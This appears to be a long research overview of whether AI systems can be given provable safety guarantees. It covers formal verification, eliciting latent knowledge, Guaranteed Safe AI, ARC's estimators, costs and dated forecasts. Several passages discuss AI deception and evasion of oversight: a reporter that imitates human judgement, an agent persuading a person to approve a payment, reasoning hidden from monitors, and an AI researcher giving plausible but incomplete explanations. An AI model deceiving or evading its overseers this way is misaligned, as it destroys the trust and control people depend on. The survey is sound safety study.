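X could be every sequence of tokens that the model accepts. Nobody could list them all, but a proof doesn't require that, since the ACAS Xu proof covers infinitely many inputs. However, no short list of conditions like the five above picks out the prompts that matter. For example, the text of a request doesn't determine whether the person who sent it intends harm. An agent will also read web pages and messages that nobody has written yet.

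S is even harder to define, because whether a response does harm depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next. No set of texts therefore contains exactly the harmful ones. For example, the same instructions for growing a bacterium could help a vaccine laboratory or a terrorist, and "You can open the valve now" is good advice unless the tank is under pressure.

Suppose S is instead the set of responses that contain a string from a list, such as the recipe for a nerve agent. A program can check whether a response is in S, but any model that repeats text on request can be made to produce one. The user only has to paste in the recipe and ask for a copy, which does no harm because the user already has it. Excluding prompts that contain the string does not fix this, because a user can supply it in two halves and ask the model to join them. A model could also give the same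 recipe in different words, and that response would not be in S. BEAVER's constraints avoid the copying problem only because each bound covers a single prompt.

Developers could also let a judge decide which outputs to flag, as in ARC's plan. "The judge never flags the output" is a precise property, but Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues warn in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that Goodhart's law applies to measurable substitutes for harm. Learning the specification from human choices has a similar weakness, because even unlimited data of most kinds would fit several accounts of what people want.

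### What a model knows and what it says

Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring that a chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, instead of requiring that it never give harmful advice. The specification then doesn't have to describe the world, because the model's own knowledge replaces that description. But a verifier would need a reliable way to read the model's beliefs.

Christiano and colleagues at ARC named this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in 2021. In the example of the diamond in the vault, suppose developers train a second system, a reporter, to answer "Is the diamond still there?" by reading the activations of the system that predicts the camera pictures. People provide the training answers by looking at the pictures.

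Two different reporters would do equally well in training. The first is honest and translates what the first system has inferred about the diamond, while the second predicts what a person would conclude from the pictures. They disagree only when a thief has tampered with the cameras convincingly, and people can't label those cases correctly. Training therefore doesn't favour the honest reporter. If such a case gets into the training data, people will label the diamond "still there", and training will favour the second reporter.

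Verifying that a model does not lie is harder when the model is more capable, because it has more information that people cannot check. A probe that detects lies about well-known facts may therefore not detect lies about information that only the model has.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach called Guaranteed Safe AI, which has three parts. A world model is an explicit mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it fails to. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, these could be equations of motion, a rule that aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other, and a proof that the system's advice always keeps them that far apart.

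The AI system itself can stay a black box if the verifier checks each of its outputs, such as a plan or a program, before anyone uses it. Each part can also be more or less rigorous, so Dalrymple and colleagues grade them separately:

| Part | Low level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
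| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, which can at least calculate how much it has not yet covered. But a high grade for the verifier does not make up for a narrow specification. The ACAS Xu proof, for example, would reach level 9 if we ignore rounding error, but its specification is only at level 3.

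People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable may be impossible. They suggest that the world model list a range of things each person might do, and that the verifier prove safety for all of them. This is sound if the range is wide enough. But for a chatbot, nearly all advice would be ruled out if the range included users following it in the worst possible way.

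### The objection that proofs cover only the model

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, a prover would need far more accurate data about the starting conditions than anyone could collect. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proofs about effects on the human body would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

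This is a strong objection to a machine that provably never makes anything harmful to people. It does not apply to one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That guarantee requires a list of sequences rather than a theory of disease, though it would not stop someone from making a pathogen missing from the list.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex. The first is that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this bound is 99% for 10,000 steps but only 37% for a million. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which is difficult for situations that have never occurred.

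They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must predict the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. This is plausible, but the system's knowledge may be in a form that nobody can audit, which is the ELK problem again. Finally, they reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. That is an advantage over tests, but an explicit assumption can still be false. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

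### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

The main programme based on this approach has moved towards narrower properties. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. The programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

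In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million set aside for that part went to tools for modelling and proof, and that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall.

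Ammann also expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. People still have to check those, so the programme is developing tools that point out hidden assumptions and awkward cases.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to get a guarantee from how a model is trained. Their Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data separates facts from claims. For example, a company's statement that its product is safe counts only as evidence that the company made the statement (*AI Safety*, 2026). Most importantly, training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, so it should have no reason to use them to influence the world.

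The designers choose a harmful event H and can describe it in ordinary language. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail asks the Predictor how much this would raise the odds of H, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the odds of H above a set limit. The main theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

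Among randomly initialised Predictors grouped by similar training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the limit, R times C, would be one in a billion.

The proof takes only a few lines because the theorem assumes that C exists. The important question is whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 critical replies to each. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

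The theorem does not assume that these errors are independent, and a single flaw, such as a general tendency to underrate the harm done by flattery, could cause all of them at once. Training builds general mechanisms that random networks lack, so C could be very large even if nothing in training rewards harm. Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Experiments could show that R is too large, but not confirm that it is small.

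The result also does not cover misuse or honest mistakes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design only partly solves ELK, since the network could hold beliefs it cannot put into words. They do not define H, and say that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably already solve alignment. Training never optimises for H, which puts less pressure on the definition, but the guardrail still depends on the Predictor interpreting it correctly.

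### Properties narrow enough to state now

The clearest candidates are properties of small controllers and ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest verifying that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials, and that AI chips work only in a certain place or for a limited time.

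Some properties of a whole system are also easier to state than those of its parts. Given a model of the road, developers can state precisely that a car never hits anyone, but not that its camera software recognises every pedestrian. Similarly, they could prove that the program that carries out an AI agent's actions never makes, for instance, a payment above $1,000 without a person's approval. The proof would hold whatever the language model wrote, so it would need no definition of harm or deception.

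For the language model itself, the only properties people can state now are rules that a program can check, usually for one prompt at a time. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but does not think it can replace work on the safety of the models. The payment limit, for example, would stop a deceptive agent from making a large payment on its own, but not from persuading someone to approve one.

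## How the cost of each route grows and how soon it could be ready

Even an exactly stated property may take too much work to check on a large model. The work required grows for a different reason on each route to a guarantee, and the number of parameters is rarely the main one.

| Route | What drives the cost | Largest model so far | Next obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Unstable units and input numbers | 138 million parameters, for small changes to one picture | Larger input sets, and attention |
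| Bounds on responses | Sequences above a probability threshold | 70 billion parameters, for one prompt and at most 32 tokens | Longer responses, and more than one prompt |
| Understanding every component | Features and their interactions | 67 million parameters | The part left unexplained |
| Compact proofs | Cases that the explanation cannot merge | Toy networks, such as one that finds the largest number | Structureless error |
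| Training on transparency tools | Repeated training runs | 14 billion parameters, for one property | Properties of the whole model |
| Estimates from the weights | Width raised to the order of the cumulants | Random MLPs, 256 units wide | Trained networks |

The model sizes are not directly comparable. BEAVER can handle models with 70 billion parameters because it runs the model without analysing its internals, whereas a compact proof has to account for every weight.

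In formal verification, each unstable unit can double the work (*Clip-and-Verify*, 2025). A bounding method that makes ten more units stable therefore cuts the worst case by a factor of 1,024, but a slightly larger input set that makes ten units unstable cancels the gain. Verifiers have become much faster, yet *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) still tests its verifier on handwritten digits and the small pictures of CIFAR-10. Verifying the program that runs a network, including its rounding, is even harder. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), networks of 64 to 512 neurons are at the upper limit of what software verifiers can handle.

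For responses of up to T tokens and a tolerance of ε, BEAVER's search needs at most T/ε forward passes. The probabilities of all unfinished responses of the same length add up to at most 1, so no more than 1/ε of them can exceed ε. But hardly any long responses stay above ε. If a model gives its most likely token a probability of 90% each time, the most likely response has a probability of 3% after 32 tokens but only 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ after 1,000, so the search would stop with nearly all of the probability unaccounted for.

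The number of features is already a problem for understanding every component of a model. In April 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but even a small model may contain a billion or more. A billion features form 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, and checking every pair would still not be enough.

Having a model describe its own activations also takes a lot of compute. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of a model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct it from the description. The first copy writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so describing one layer's activations for a 10,000-token conversation takes millions of tokens. Anthropic considers this impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

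Testing whether a transparency tool stays accurate under training requires repeated training runs, which are quick on small models. If one run took a week on a frontier model, 100 in a row would take almost two years.

### Extrapolating ARC's estimator to the size of GPT-3

ARC's route has the clearest formulas, so it is the easiest to extrapolate. Let n be a network's width, L its number of hidden layers and K the highest order of cumulants that the estimator tracks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ. For K of at least 3, their fastest version takes time roughly proportional to L²nᴷ, and a single run of the network takes about Ln² operations. If we ignore constant factors,

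cost = Lnᴷ⁻² runs of the network, accuracy = that of (n/L)ᴷ samples.

GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. For a random MLP with these dimensions, the formulas give:

| Highest order K | Computation, in runs of the network | Samples that would be equally accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 million | 2.1 million |
| 4 | 14 billion | 270 million |
| 5 | 180 trillion | 34 billion |

With third-order cumulants (K = 3), the estimator would be slightly less than twice as efficient as sampling. With fourth-order cumulants, it would be about 54 times less efficient than sampling. Its advantage at K = 3 is n²/L⁴, where n is the width and L is the depth, so the width has to grow with the square of the depth to preserve it. A 96-layer network would have to be about 147,000 units wide, or 12 times as wide as GPT-3, to give the same advantage as a four-layer network of width 256.

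Results from ARC's contest support the formula for the error. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that one team found the error grew as depth to the power 2.69 for K = 3 and 4.13 for K = 4, close to the conjectured 3 and 4. The networks in the first phase were 256 units wide and had 32 hidden layers. At that size, sampling is better by a factor of 16 according to the formulas.

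The same team also showed why the extrapolation may be too pessimistic. Compressing the fourth-order information instead of tracking all of it cut the error by 48% and took about 1/200 of the computation. The error was still about eight times that of a carefully structured form of sampling. The second phase, described in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, used networks 1,024 units wide with 16 layers, for which the formulas give the estimator a 16-fold advantage. The extrapolation also concerns average outputs, whereas ARC's estimator had its greatest advantage on rare events.

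For trained networks, the extrapolation could be wrong by any amount in either direction. If a dangerous behaviour depends on a combination of 30 activations, an estimator that tracked every thirtieth-order cumulant at GPT-3's width would need about 10¹²² numbers. If an explanation specified the few cumulants that matter, the estimator could need only a modest amount of computation, but nobody knows whether such explanations exist for large models or how much computation it would take to find them.

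### What a guarantee costs in capability

Inspecting a finished model does not make it less capable, but most of the stronger guarantees require changing the model or how it runs. Certified training makes classifiers less accurate, randomised smoothing multiplies the computation needed for each answer, and weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation.

ARC hopes for a "manageable alignment tax", meaning a modest extra cost for a safe model.

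The extra computation each method needs is easier to judge as a delay. If the effective computation behind leading models grows tenfold a year, a developer whose method doubles the computation needed, as ARC's might, would be less than four months behind its competitors. A developer using weight-sparse models would be two to three years behind.

Few developers would accept a delay of years unless their competitors did too. Amodei argues that an American lead of one or two years over China could decide whether interpretability is ready in time, because American companies could use part of the lead for safety. He expects that competition would make any slowdown practically impossible if both countries reached powerful AI at the same time. Weight-sparse training could take up that whole lead. Developers are more likely to accept the loss of ability that comes with a guarantee in a small component,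 such as an aircraft controller or a classifier that screens messages, where the loss matters less or a bigger network can make up for it.

### Dated forecasts

In April 2025, Amodei said Anthropic aimed to have interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), meaning a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models.

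By December 2026, Anthropic had made progress but was still far from the first goal. In an auditing game published in May, investigators had to find the hidden motive behind a model's odd behaviour without seeing its training data. They succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with Anthropic's natural language autoencoders and in less than 3% without them. The game was artificial and used an old model, so newer tools may do better on real problems.

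The company's interpretability team used to focus on understanding models completely, but now gives more weight to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor from the outside. Simpler tools could still meet the 2027 goal, since detecting most problems does not require complete understanding, but detecting most problems would not provide a worst-case guarantee.

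Christiano's estimates in *Returning to ARC*, from August 2026, are lower and more specific. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, including for models trained on real-world data, and to use those explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. He thinks ARC's work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%.

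He also sees a significant chance that, if the approach fails, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months (between February and August 2027). Other parts of the plan will take longer. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC will not be able to test methods for specifying what a model should be aligned to "for years".

Many forecasters expect AI to replace researchers sooner than that. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If these dates are right, such systems will exist years before Amodei's "MRI for AI".

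Christiano expects that efforts to delay dangerous AI will gain months or years rather than decades, and thinks a delay of four years is less likely than not. He also puts the chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman at only 20% to 30%. Otherwise, careful use of those methods could in principle be enough. He therefore presents ARC's work as a backup plan, which can be justified by a 10% chance of success even though that would be far too low for the only plan.

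### Whether AI will do the work

Proponents of guarantees respond to the short timelines by arguing that AI will do most of the research. This argument is most convincing for mathematical proofs. The seL4 operating system kernel, a well-known example of verified software, has 8,700 lines of code and needed about 165,000 lines of proof, or about 19 for every line of code. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who moved from formal methods to testing because proofs were so hard to scale, regards the best models of late 2025 as a step change. They can propose long proofs, and a proof checker rejects any that are wrong, so nobody has to trust the AI. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also came with a machine-checked proof.

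Donaldson is less optimistic about automatic verification, which is limited by the number of cases to check, because "a clever language model cannot make the state space of a system smaller". He expects AI to help by tuning verifiers and building new tools, as Claude Code did with Vibecheck. A proof checker also cannot detect a mistake in the specification.

His own project, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. This software has an unusually clear specification, because a transformer computes each next token's probabilities by a fixed formula from its weights and the preceding text. A proof would establish that the software follows this formula and therefore runs the model correctly, but not that the model is safe.

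AI could help most with compact proofs, which people have so far designed by hand for toy examples. AI agents could try thousands of explanations, and a checker would accept only valid bounds. But some structureless error may have no short explanation for the agents to find.

AI agents can also run alignment experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, in models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one for about half an hour on a single processor. A separate program scored the results on several benchmarks and rejected methods that made the model less capable.

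The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven problems for which 28 experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. It still shows that agents can search many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour per agent, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the researchers.

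Chen and colleagues chose these problems because they could use a benchmark to determine whether a method works. They excluded harder tasks, such as eliciting what a model knows, where people could miss an agent's errors because their own judgement is flawed. Methods optimised on a single benchmark did not generalise, so more than one was needed.

The routes differ in how easily someone could check the work of an AI:

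| Route | What an AI would deliver | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | A proof or a counterexample | A program can check either |
| Bounds on responses | A list of branches and their probabilities | Run the model on the same branches |
| Compact proofs | A bound and the argument for it | A program can check both |
| Understanding every component | Descriptions of parts | Test their predictions, though this does not show that nothing is missing |
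| Training on transparency tools | A tool or a trained model | Compare with labelled examples, if there are reliable ones |
| Estimates from the weights | A probability | Sample, if the event is common enough |

ARC's contest is an attempt to make the last kind of work checkable. AIcrowd encourages contestants to use language models, partly to test how far AI can get by improving a clear score. The organisers can compute that score because the average output of a small random network is easy to measure with enough samples. No such measurement exists for a catastrophe with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Automatic scoring isn't foolproof either. According to jamesrahenry, two leading entries in the first phase had errors lower than any published technique could explain, and the organisers removed them from the public ranking.

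Explanations in words are the hardest to check. Anthropic found that its natural language autoencoders sometimes invent details about a conversation. Anyone can catch these errors by reading the conversation, but false statements about the model's reasoning are much harder to detect. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes in the explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods.

A deceptive AI doing the research would make this worse, because it could give plausible explanations that leave out the dangerous mechanism. Christiano worries that AI-written conceptual research may remain "slop" optimised to look good in the short term, and that people may be unable to tell whether an AI assistant has found a real threat. More AI labour would then produce more explanations without helping people tell which to trust.
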